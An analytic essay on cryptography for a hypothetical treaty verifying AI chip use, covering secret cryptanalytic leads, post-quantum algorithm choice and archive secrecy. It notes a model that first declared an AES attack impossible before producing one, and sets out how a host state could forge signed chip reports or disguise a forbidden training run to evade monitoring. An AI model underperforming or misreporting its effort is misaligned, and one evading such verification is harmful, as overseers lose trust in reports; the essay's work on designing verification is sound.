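Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, almost certainly contained a planted weakness. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and anyone who knows the number linking them can predict all later output after seeing about 32 bytes. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, and press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents implicated the NSA in 2013. Someone else had already exploited the design in 2012, when intruders replaced one of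 the points in Juniper's firewalls with their own. Juniper did not disclose this until 2015.

The longest-lasting secret relied on owning a supplier more than on mathematics. In 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to governments around the world. The CIA kept its share until 2018, and journalists published the full story in 2020. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company.

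Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft certificate from 2010. Its makers forged the certificate by exploiting collisions in the old hash function MD5. A collision is a pair of files with the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Academics had published MD5 collisions in 2004 and used them to forge a certificate in 2008. Flame's makers had their own variant of the attack, but they succeeded because one Microsoft service still used MD5.

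| Case | Secret from | Public from | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA at GCHQ | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |
| Dual EC DRBG | 2006 or earlier | 2007 as a suspicion, 2013 in press reports | 1 to 7 years |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 years |
| Flame's forged certificate | 2010 or earlier | 2012 | At least 2 years |

Of the two purely mathematical leads, one lasted four years and the other at least 16. A planted weakness can give a much longer lead, since outsiders cannot rediscover it by working on the same problem. Rival states therefore have a good reason to choose their algorithms jointly.

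The sample is small and biased because it contains only secrets that came out. Soghoian notes that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, so longer leads may still be secret. Short leads may be missing too, since an agency has no reason to mention a discovery that an academic repeats a year later.

AI probably shortens the time that one party can stay ahead in mathematics. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and Schneier expects openly available models to catch up within months. Google's elliptic-curve team kept its quantum circuits secret in March 2026, and other researchers published comparable ones in June. But the team had announced how small its circuits were, so others knew what to aim for. A rival that keeps its attack secret gives no such hint. A state with much better models than anyone else could also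 make many discoveries before the others make one.

Mosca's test can allow for a secret lead. If a rival is *L* years ahead of the public, and *z* is the number of years until the public learns of a break, there will be trouble if

*x* + *y* + *L* > *z*.

In the earlier example, the attestation keys had seven years to spare if the break came in 2044. A four-year lead would reduce that margin to three years. With a 16-year lead, the rival could forge reports from 2028 until the last old chips retire in 2037. A lead that long is plausible for a mathematical attack but much less so for a large quantum computer, which requires factories, suppliers and thousands of engineers.

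### What a rival could do with a secret break

In the hypothetical treaty described earlier, an inspecting state with a secret way to break the encryption would probably start by reading the sealed logs. It already has the files and can decrypt them on its own computers without the host noticing, so it risks exposure only when it acts on what it has read.

The host's best use of a secret attack is to forge compliant reports. It runs a forbidden training program, blocks the true reports from the chips involved, and sends false ones signed with those chips' attestation keys. If breaking a key costs $10 million, the cheapest target is the root key, which lets the host certify any number of imaginary chips. The inspecting state can prevent this by recording every chip's public key at installation and rejecting reports signed with any other key.

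The host then has to break the keys of real chips. With the best publicly known method for ordinary computers, breaking *k* keys on the same curve takes only about √*k* times as long as breaking one. Breaking all 10,000 keys would therefore cost about $1 billion instead of $100 billion, although the undisclosed attack may scale differently. A great power might still pay $1 billion, but the inspecting state should keep a register of keys anyway because it costs almost nothing.

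Framing the other side is the use of a secret attack most likely to reveal it. If the inspecting state publishes a fabricated report of a violation, the host knows it is false. The host may first suspect a stolen key or a disloyal official, but it will soon suspect the signature scheme. It can also produce the genuine report for the same day. Two conflicting reports with valid signatures from one chip are strong evidence that someone has the chip's key. They do not show which report is forged or who forged it, because a guilty host could have created the innocent version itself. A state might therefore frame its rival only when it wants a pretext for leaving the treaty.

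Either state could also forge a signature on false software. Hurst notes that an attacker who can forge signatures can sign an update without waiting for a quantum computer. The inspecting state, for example, could use a false update to make the guarantee processors leak the host's data. But false software remains on the victim's machines, where a specialist may find it, as happened with Flame.

| Use of the break | Who gains | What it leaves behind | Risk of exposure |
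|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sealed logs | Inspecting state | Nothing on the host's systems | Low until the reader acts |
| Forging compliant reports | Host state | False reports in the other side's archive | Moderate, higher with physical checks |
| Framing | Inspecting state | An accusation that the victim knows is false | Very high |
| Signing false software | Either | Code on the victim's machines | High |

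The table suggests that a patient rival would read encrypted data for years but rarely forge any. Most of the harm would then be to secrecy, and fixing the cryptography later can't make the exposed data secret again.

### Signs that a victim might see

A state that reads its rival's secrets eventually wants to use them. In the Second World War, British commanders who had located a convoy by reading enemy messages often sent a reconnaissance plane to be seen nearby before they attacked, to hide how they had found it. President Reagan was less careful in 1986, when he publicly cited the contents of Libyan messages about a bombing in Berlin. Iran, which like Libya used Crypto AG's cipher machines, became suspicious and arrested one of the company's salesmen six years later.

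A host could test whether a rival has secretly broken its encryption by encrypting a false detail, such as the address of a nonexistent chip warehouse, and waiting to see whether inspectors ask to visit it. The host could put the false detail in other government messages that use the same encryption, but not in a treaty log, since that would violate the treaty. If inspectors never ask, the rival may still have broken the encryption and be too cautious to reveal it.

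Another possible sign is that a rival suddenly stops using an algorithm in its own systems. After the NSA became less supportive of elliptic curves in 2015, some cryptographers wondered whether it had a secret attack on them. The question is still open, and Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies found. This sign is now almost useless. Nearly every government is abandoning elliptic curves because of quantum computers, so a state with a secret attack can switch without attracting attention.

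Even an unusual event may have an innocent explanation. Hours after the US warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. A nervous owner most likely moved them, but the signatures can't confirm this, because a thief who had computed the private keys would have made equally valid ones.

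Inspectors can catch forged reports most easily with evidence from outside the cryptography. If the reports show 10,000 chips nearly idle while the site's power meter shows them at full load, one of the two is wrong. But electricity use shows how much the chips worked and little about what they did, so a careful host would report roughly the true number of operations and describe one forbidden training run as hundreds of small permitted jobs. To catch that, inspectors would need to rerun randomly chosen reported jobs on their own computers.

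### Whether fear alone can ruin a treaty

Verification may fail even if no state has broken the cryptography. If each state fears that the other can forge signatures, neither has much reason to believe a clean report. No state can prove that it has no secret attack, because it cannot show inspectors every file in its intelligence agencies, and inspectors could not know that they had seen them all.

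Recent events give this argument some support. By the afternoon of 5 December, bitcoin was more than 25% below its price four days earlier, although nobody had shown the public an attack. Other worries about AI were also pushing markets down that week. Segal observes in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that many people took the announcements to mean that current encryption was at risk, which the agencies had not said. Denials don't settle such matters either. In 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious bug in encryption software. The NSA denied it, and the public has never been able to check.

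But fear usually weakens evidence without making it worthless, as a simple calculation shows. Let *b* be the chance that a host has a secret break. A host with a break cheats with probability *c*, and one without cheats with probability *a*. Assume that only a host with a break can cheat and still send clean reports, and that a separate physical check catches such a host with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After clean reports and a clean physical check, the chance that the host is cheating is

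*bc*(1 − *d*) / [*bc*(1 − *d*) + *b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*)].

The next table uses invented values, with *c* at 50% and *a* at 20%.

| Chance of a secret break | Chance of cheating before any evidence | After clean signed reports | With a physical check that catches 70% | With a physical check that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
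| 50% | 35% | 28% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 23% | 9% |

If the chance of a secret break is 10%, signed reports still cut the chance of cheating from 23% to 6%, but if it is 50%, they barely help. The argument from fear is therefore correct when suspicion is strong, and strong suspicion of 256-bit curves has been reasonable since the December disclosures. A good physical check lowers the risk in every row where a break is possible, because it works even if the signatures fail.

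The check has to be independent of the chips' cryptography. A power meter that signs its readings with P-256 would fail on the same day as the chips. Inspectors should read such meters in person, or the meters should use a different kind of signature scheme. Physical checks also don't keep data secret, so they can't protect a host that is worried about its sealed logs.

The other main way to reduce the fear is to use schemes of different designs together. If a rival has a 10% chance of having broken each of two schemes, and the chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of having broken both. The chances are probably not fully independent, since an AI model good enough to break one scheme is more likely to break the other, so the true figure is somewhere between 1% and 10%.

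Each state can also attack the treaty's algorithms with its own best AI models. If they find no attack, a rival whose models are no better probably has none either. Some current policies hinder this testing. According to Schneier, OpenAI has told its researchers to stop working on breaking cryptography, and both companies are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. The safeguards make misuse harder, but they leave more of the testing to intelligence agencies, which don't publish. In their joint statement, the two companies cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

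### Proving an attack without revealing it

A state can prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works, though it cannot prove that it has none. For elliptic curves, the two states could each contribute a random number and hash the pair to a point on P-256, so that neither knows the point's discrete logarithm. If one state returned the correct logarithm a week later, the other could check it in less than a second and would learn that an attack exists and takes no more than a week. Both states have to contribute to the point, because a state that chose it alone could submit a third country's public key and receive the private key.

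A state can demonstrate an attack by running it only if it has enough computing power. An attack that needs 2<sup>90</sup> steps might be impractical today and still make a 30-year plan insecure. A state that found such an attack could break a smaller curve as partial evidence, or give a zero-knowledge proof that it has a method that takes a stated number of steps.

In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues proved that they had designed circuits for an attack, without publishing the circuits. The circuits need a quantum computer that nobody is known to have, so the proof does not show that the team could break a key. No two governments are known to have exchanged a proof of this kind.

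### Whether a rival would disclose

A state that tells its rival about a cryptographic attack it has found gives up an intelligence advantage, so its decision depends largely on how long that advantage would last. A state that expects to stay ahead for 15 years can read encrypted archives throughout that time and has little reason to disclose the attack. The secret is worth much less if the state expects its rival to find the same attack within months, and its own systems are then in danger too. AI may be shortening these leads, which would favor disclosure.

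In December 2026, the US government publicly told American companies to hurry to drop the suspect algorithms. It could not do this without also warning rivals such as China, though it probably did not intend to help them. Any government that follows the NSA's advice will drop the algorithms without learning how to attack them. Two treaty parties could agree to warn each other in the same way, by naming the scheme to abandon without revealing how to attack it. Emergency procedures in the treaty would then set the timetable for replacing it.

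Such warnings would be hard to keep within governments. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 3 December, only a day after the NSA's announcement, that OpenAI and Anthropic were the source of the findings. The method, which is what an attacker needs, has stayed secret for longer.

An independent group could help judge a warning. Anthropic showed its lattice research to several outside researchers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some of them later joined the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members assess discoveries and advise on disclosure (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*). A similar panel with members from both treaty parties could use published test keys to check a claimed attack without seeing the method.

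The December case was easy in some respects because the discoverers were companies with their own systems to protect and customers to reassure. An intelligence agency has different incentives. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian considers it biased toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Other states could not verify a promise to disclose in any case, because a state that hid an attack would look exactly like one that had found nothing.

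## Choosing algorithms meant to last for decades

A treaty party cannot count on its rival to warn it when an algorithm fails, but it can choose algorithms that are unlikely to fail together. NIST's *Post-quantum cryptography* lists three finished standards and says the institute is still evaluating other algorithms as backups. The candidates differ mainly in size and in the mathematical problem an attacker would have to solve.

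### Lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds. Most lattice schemes use a version of this problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to solve equations whose answers are slightly wrong.

Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) gives a small example with the secret numbers *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. The owner publishes these equations, of which the first two are off by one:

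2*a* + 3*b* = 14
*a* + 4*b* = 13
3*a* + *b* = 9

Solving the first two equations in the usual way gives *a* = 3.4 and *b* = 2.4, which is wrong. To encrypt one bit, a sender can add the second and third equations to get 4*a* + 5*b* = 22. The sender sends this equation unchanged for a 0, or adds 10 to the answer for a 1. The owner knows the true answer is 23, so 22 must mean 0 and 32 must mean 1. An eavesdropper could find two unknowns by trial and error, but not a thousand.

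ML-KEM, the US standard for key exchange, works in much the same way. One computer publishes the equations, the other uses them to encrypt a random value, and both turn that value into a shared key. The coefficients come in blocks of 256 by 256 numbers. One row determines the whole block, because the other rows are shifted copies of it, with the sign changed for numbers that wrap around. This regularity makes the lattice "structured", the scheme fast and its keys small. The block size, 256, is called the ring size. The blocks form a square grid, and the number along each side is called the rank, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM.

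ML-DSA, the signature standard, uses the same kind of lattice. The signer hides the secret numbers behind random ones, then answers a challenge computed from the message. If an answer would reveal something about the secret, the signer discards it and tries again, usually a few times. Anyone can check the final answer against the public key.

FrodoKEM is a key exchange without ML-KEM's repeated rows. Its largest version has 1,344 rows of unrelated coefficients, so an attacker has no pattern to exploit. But that version's public key is about 14 times as large as ML-KEM's. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, calls FrodoKEM the more conservative choice, according to KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026).

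### Error-correcting codes

Phones and spacecraft use error-correcting codes to repair messages damaged in transmission. Repairing a message is easy if the code has a known pattern and very hard if the code looks random. HQC, which NIST has picked as a backup for ML-KEM, relies on this difference. The sender encodes a random value and deliberately adds too many errors for anyone to correct. The receiver uses a private key to cancel enough of them for an ordinary code to repair the rest.

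A breakthrough in attacking lattice-based cryptography would not automatically weaken HQC. But HQC also has some algebraic regularity, because it builds its large tables by shifting a single row.

Classic McEliece, a code-based scheme whose basic design dates from 1978, does not use the shifted rows. Its public key is larger than a megabyte, which is awkward for a website that sends a new key to every visitor. The size would matter much less for the sealed logs in the invented treaty, because they all use the disputes panel's one public key.

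### Hash functions

A signature scheme can also rely only on a hash function. To prepare to sign one number from 0 to 15, the signer picks a secret value, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the result. To sign the number 6, it reveals the value after six hashes, and anyone can hash that value nine more times to check that it produces the published result.

A forger could hash the revealed value once more and claim that the digit was 7. To prevent this, the signer uses separate chains to sign a checksum that falls whenever a digit rises. The forger would then have to run a checksum chain backward. With 64 chains for a 256-bit message hash and three for the checksum, the signer can sign any message, but only once. A second signature with the same chains would reveal more values, which a forger could combine with the first set to forge a signature.

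LMS and XMSS get around this limit by preparing many one-time keys. They hash the keys in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, which becomes the public key. A tree of height 20 built this way has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, one-time keys. Each signature includes the 20 hashes needed to compute the public key from its one-time key.

The signer has to keep a record of which keys it has used, which is why these schemes are called stateful. In ordinary systems, restoring a backup can accidentally reset this record. Under a treaty, the host owns the chip and might reset the record on purpose, because two reports signed with the same one-time key could help it forge a third.

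SLH-DSA, the third finished standard, needs no counter. Its trees are so large that the signer can choose a position by hashing the message, and each key at the bottom can safely sign several messages in case two are assigned the same one. This makes the signatures much larger. All three schemes would probably remain secure if someone found collisions in their hash functions, the failure that broke MD5 and SHA-1, because forging a signature is harder than finding two files with the same hash when the forger can choose both.

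fprox, in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, notes that an attack on lattices would leave both SLH-DSA and HQC untouched.

### Sizes

The sizes in this table come from the published standards, except those for FrodoKEM, HQC and Classic McEliece, which come from the designers' specifications. Each row shows the strongest version, but LMS and XMSS use a 256-bit hash and a tree of height 20. A ciphertext is what the sender transmits to establish a key.

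| Algorithm | Use | Rests on | Public key (bytes) | Ciphertext or signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-1024 | Key exchange | Structured lattice | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | Key exchange | Unstructured lattice | 21,520 | 21,696 |
| HQC-5 | Key exchange | Structured code | About 7,200 | About 14,400 |
| Classic McEliece | Key exchange | Code | 1,357,824 | 208 |
| ECDSA P-384, for comparison | Signature | Discrete logarithms | 96 | 96 |
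| ML-DSA-87 | Signature | Structured lattice | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | Signature | Hash function | 64 | 29,792 |
| LMS | Signature, with a counter | Hash function | 56 | 1,772 |
| XMSS | Signature, with a counter | Hash function | 68 | 2,820 |

### The lattice papers of 30 November 2026

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November, based on work by an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeated rows in structured lattices. Researchers had thought the work needed to break such a lattice grew exponentially with the ring size, but with the new algorithm it grows much more slowly, at a quasi-polynomial rate.

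CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly

*n*<sup>poly(*k*) log *n*</sup>,

where *n* is the ring size, *k* is the rank and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel that Anthropic briefed in advance. The rank appears in the exponent, so raising it makes the attack much more expensive. ML-KEM and ML-DSA happen to gain strength in just this way. They keep *n* at 256 and raise the rank.

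The new attack cannot practically break lattice cryptography at the sizes in use. CIRG estimates that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. Older attacks need far less computation but are still impractical. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) reports Cloudflare's estimate that the new attack would need at least billions of logical qubits, compared with about 1,200 to break elliptic-curve cryptography.

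To simplify the formula, suppose the attack takes 2<sup>*c*(log₂ *n*)²</sup> operations, where *c* covers the rank and the other details of the method. With *n* = 256, this is 2<sup>64*c*</sup>, so CIRG's estimate implies that *c* is above 15 for ML-KEM-512. If someone improved the attack enough to reduce *c* to 2, it would take 2<sup>128</sup> operations and cryptographers would start to worry. The higher ranks of ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 should give a larger *c*, and so a larger margin against improved attacks.

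The other three papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for schemes such as FrodoKEM.

CIRG notes that other researchers have recently found another threat to structured lattices, attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain search problems are.

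CIRG nevertheless recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer resources. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to make individual schemes easy to replace. It also recommends that NIST and other bodies standardize more varied schemes, even if they are less efficient.

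### How far to trust structured lattices

For most users, the lattice standards are still safe. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use them to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy. Before the papers appeared, PQShield (2026), a company that sells post-quantum products, had judged ML-KEM robust against all known threats. Anthropic still ranks the two standards among "the strongest public key algorithms available", according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

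However, the company has less confidence in them over the long term, and a treaty depends on long-term security. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls structured lattices an avoidable risk. When NIST made its choice, he asked why it did not accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and he never got a satisfying answer. Tsai (2026) records in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* that Aaronson, after reading the paper, stressed that the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve the attack's dependence on rank. ML-KEM-512 has a rank of only 2, so a huge constant factor provides most of its protection, and researchers often manage to shrink such factors. According to KIberblick, the cryptographer Chris Peikert replies that the attack enlarges the lattice to enormous dimensions and that avoiding this would take new ideas.

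The history of lattice schemes gives the pessimists some support. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein reviews it in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. Early designs used lattices of rank 1, and researchers later found a fast quantum attack on a famous encryption system of this type. The designers of what became ML-KEM moved to higher ranks in response to such advances. Ordinary attacks have also improved steadily. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a lattice of dimension 256 would take about 2<sup>150</sup> operations, but later attacks showed that this was far too high. Papers in October 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 each claimed to remove a few more bits of security.

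Bernstein showed that an attacker who collected 2<sup>40</sup> ciphertexts sent to one key of FrodoKEM's smallest version could feasibly decrypt one of them, and the designers changed the scheme. The disputes panel in the invented treaty would receive only about 91 million logs (roughly 2<sup>26</sup>) in 25 years, but the attack shows that an unstructured lattice does not guarantee a sound design.

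Quantum attacks on lattices in general have also been studied less than non-quantum attacks. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack that would have affected unstructured lattices too, but other researchers found an error in it about a week later. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) describes the episode as a sign that much remained unexplored.

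If attacks on ML-KEM improve, a website can replace it within a few years, but a host state cannot replace it in a log that it sealed in 2028 and wants to keep secret until 2053. For such records, ML-KEM is therefore reasonable as one half of a hybrid but a poor choice on its own.

The same reasoning counts against FN-DSA, a forthcoming US signature standard with smaller signatures than ML-DSA. FN-DSA raises its security by doubling the ring size from 512 to 1,024, which hinders the new attack less than raising the rank would.

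### HAWK, SIKE and what AI testing is worth

HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. In July 2026, Anthropic published a much better attack on it. An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000, supervised by someone who was not a lattice specialist. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found a hidden symmetry in the lattice that made the attack possible. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but they had not found one.

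The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for researchers, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> operations. The Hacker News reports that this takes less than four hours on a 96-core server. The estimates for the two full-sized versions fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>. Both are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July because the larger keys needed to restore its security would have made it uncompetitive.

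SIKE, an earlier candidate, failed completely. It relied on maps between elliptic curves and attracted interest because its keys were small. In July 2022, NIST advanced it to another round of its main competition. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The attack used a theorem from 1997, which predated SIKE, but nobody had seen the connection. AI models trained on a large part of the mathematical literature may be especially good at finding such connections.

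Surviving AI testing is therefore some evidence that an algorithm is secure, but how much depends on how thoroughly the model searched for attacks. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to improve on attacks against AES, the model replied that this was impossible. After several blunt prompts, it made an attack on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, AES would have seemed to pass the test even though the model had barely searched for attacks.

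The value of a serious test depends on how likely it is to find an existing flaw. If a scheme has a 10% chance of containing a flaw and the test would find an existing flaw half the time, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If the test would find the flaw nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, and a result from 2026 is weak evidence of what the models of 2040 will find. Anthropic notes that in a single year, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws in expert designs.

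CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which schemes they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. Two treaty parties should exchange the same details when they test an algorithm. They should also repeat the tests with each new generation of models, because passing once shows only that a scheme resisted the models available at the time.

### Hybrids

A hybrid key exchange runs two schemes and hashes the two shared secrets together to make one key. An eavesdropper who breaks only one scheme still lacks the other secret needed to compute the key. The most common version on the web combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme. According to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025), ML-KEM-768 needs 2,272 bytes for each exchange and X25519 needs 64, so keeping the older scheme adds little data.

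In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the same message with two schemes, and the checker accepts the message only if both signatures verify. If the checker accepted either signature alone, a forger could attack just the weaker scheme. The checker must also reject a message if someone has removed one of its signatures. The simplest safeguard is for the chip's certificate to state that its two keys are valid only together.

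The NSA long discouraged hybrids in national security systems, saying that it trusted the new algorithms on their own and that hybrids would add complexity and require a second migration to remove the older algorithm. The BSI recommended hybrids for key exchange. The dispute spread to the IETF, the internet standards body, where a working group voted in mid-2026 on a standard for using ML-KEM alone. Bernstein campaigned against it, partly because ML-KEM's reference software had already needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks that revealed secrets. In a hybrid, the second scheme keeps data safe while engineers fix such flaws in the first.

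The NSA is right that complexity causes mistakes, and KIberblick warns that a homemade hybrid can be less secure than either scheme alone. But timing leaks matter more when the adversary owns the chip and can measure it for years, so treaty designers have a stronger reason than most to accept a hybrid's extra code.

A treaty should also go beyond the usual hybrid of an elliptic curve and a post-quantum scheme, and combine two post-quantum schemes from different families. Given the undisclosed weaknesses in current cryptography, the elliptic curve may already offer no protection against a great power, and it will offer none against a large quantum computer. Combining ML-KEM with FrodoKEM would only partly solve the problem, because a general attack on learning with errors would break both.

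### Algorithms chosen by rival states

Each state may suspect the other of promoting an algorithm that it can secretly break, as happened with Dual EC DRBG. A simple compromise is a hybrid in which each state nominates one scheme and the system requires both. Each state's own scheme then protects it even if the other's contains a planted weakness.

This works less well if both states choose from the same family of algorithms. A smaller Chinese competition that ended in 2020 gave its top prizes to lattice schemes. Three of the four winners of South Korea's competition in 2025 also use lattices, and the country published draft standards in November 2026. China has not yet chosen any winners in its current competition. If it chooses a structured-lattice signature, pairing that scheme with ML-DSA would guard against a planted weakness but not against a better version of Anthropic's attack.

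The two states should therefore agree on the families first, and then each nominate a scheme from a different family. For example, the United States might nominate ML-DSA, and China a hash-based signature that uses SM3, its national hash function. Hash-based schemes leave little room for a planted weakness outside the hash function. However, SM3 is similar in design to the American SHA-256, so SHA-3, which works quite differently, would add more variety.

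A treaty signed before China finishes its competition should start with schemes that both countries have studied for years. It could adopt a Chinese standard later, after outside researchers have had time to attack it. Early testing has already exposed flaws, which is a good reason to wait.

### Storing 21.9 billion signatures

The usual objection to conservative schemes is that their signatures are large. To estimate how much this would matter for a treaty, suppose that 100,000 chips each send one signed report an hour for 25 years. Each chip, counting any replacements, signs 24 × 365 × 25 = 219,000 reports, so the archive receives 21.9 billion signatures.

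| Signature scheme | Bytes per report | Total after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 2.1 TB |
| LMS, height 20 | 1,772 | 39 TB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 101 TB |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 29,792 | 652 TB |
| ML-DSA-87 and SLH-DSA-256s together | 34,419 | 754 TB |

An SLH-DSA-256s signature takes up about 310 times as much space as an ECDSA signature, but the total is still small for a government. If storage costs $50 per terabyte, one copy of the largest archive in the table costs about $38,000. Sending both signatures from every chip would need about 7.6 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections provide.

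Computing the signatures takes longer than storing them. One SLH-DSA-256s signature requires roughly three million hash computations, so a small guarantee processor that computes a million hashes per second would need about three seconds to sign each hourly report. A much slower processor could sign each report with ML-DSA and sign each day's 24 reports together with SLH-DSA. That would reduce total storage to about 128 TB, but the inspecting state would have to wait up to a day for the SLH-DSA signature.

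LMS is the smallest of the post-quantum options in the table. Signing 219,000 reports would need a tree height of at least 18, which would provide 262,144 one-time keys, but LMS comes only in heights of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so the chip needs height 20. A chip that retires after six years signs about 52,600 times and still needs height 20, because height 15 allows only 32,768 signatures. Building a tree of that height takes about nine billion hashes, or two and a half hours on the same small processor, but the factory has to do this only once.

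The main difficulty with LMS is maintaining the counter that tracks used keys. The chip must record each key as used before it releases the signature, and after a power failure it should skip some keys to be safe. If it skips 100 keys each time, the spare keys cover about 8,300 restarts, or nearly one a day for 25 years. These precautions fail if the host can open the chip and turn back the counter, so LMS is a poor choice for reports from hardware that the host controls.

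### What to use for each purpose

| Use | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to sealed logs | FrodoKEM-1344 with Classic McEliece | Nobody can protect a copied log again later, and the pair adds only about 22 KB to each log |
| Encrypted link | ML-KEM-1024 with HQC-5 | Both are small enough for frequent use, and they rest on different problems |
| Contents of logs and links | AES-256 | The best attacks, including those found by AI, remain far from the full cipher |
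| Hourly reports and chip certificates | ML-DSA-87 with SLH-DSA-256s | A forger must break both a lattice and a hash function, and neither scheme needs a counter |
| Root keys | Two SLH-DSA-256s keys, one using SHA-2 and one using SHA-3 | They may have to last for the whole treaty, and they sign so rarely that size hardly matters |
| Software updates | LMS, with the signing key in jointly guarded hardware | Chips can check it quickly, and a few signatures a year make the counter manageable |
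| Fingerprints and commitments | SHA-512 | It leaves a wide margin against both quantum computers and better ordinary attacks |

NIST planned to finish the HQC standard in 2027. If the link has to operate before then, FrodoKEM-1344 can replace HQC, although both halves of the hybrid would then depend on lattices.

A chip with room for only one signature scheme should use SLH-DSA-256s. The scheme's security depends on a hash function, which the treaty needs anyway for fingerprints and commitments, whereas ML-DSA would add a second assumption that could fail independently. A host might still try to disturb the processor while it signs, since a single error at the wrong moment can make signatures easier to forge. The processor should therefore compute each signature twice and release it only if the two results match.

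## Keeping archived verification records secret

Strong algorithms make it less likely that a rival will ever read the sealed logs. The treaty's designers can reduce the risk further by limiting what goes into the archive and choosing who holds the keys. How much protection a record needs depends on how long it would be useful to a rival.

### How long each kind of record stays sensitive

A log detailed enough for inspectors to rerun a training job would have to include the model's weights and the training code. Both usually lose much of their value within a few years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its weights secret, but by July 2024 anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar ability. Training methods spread too, as researchers publish and change jobs. The main exception is a model with a skill that would stay dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

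Data center layouts stay sensitive for longer. Operators replace the chips every few years, but the building, power lines and cooling plant may stay in use for decades, and a plan of them would help a saboteur throughout that time. An IBM specialist in *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?* (Caballar, 2026) gives an aerospace firm's engine plans as a similar example of a secret worth waiting years to read.

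Records of military work probably stay sensitive longest. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to cover these uses. Old military and intelligence messages can matter for decades. In the Venona project, American codebreakers worked from 1943 to 1980 on Soviet messages sent mostly in the 1940s. Messages from 1944 led them to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs in 1949.

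American secrecy rules give a rough guide to these lifetimes. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, opened most classified records after 25 years. It let agencies withhold war plans still in effect and current weaknesses of important facilities for longer. They could keep the names of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction secret for more than 50 years.

Inspectors also need to keep secrets from a host that might cheat, including which jobs they chose to rerun and what made them suspicious. These records stay sensitive for as long as inspectors use the same methods.

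| Record | Likely to stay sensitive for |
|---|---|
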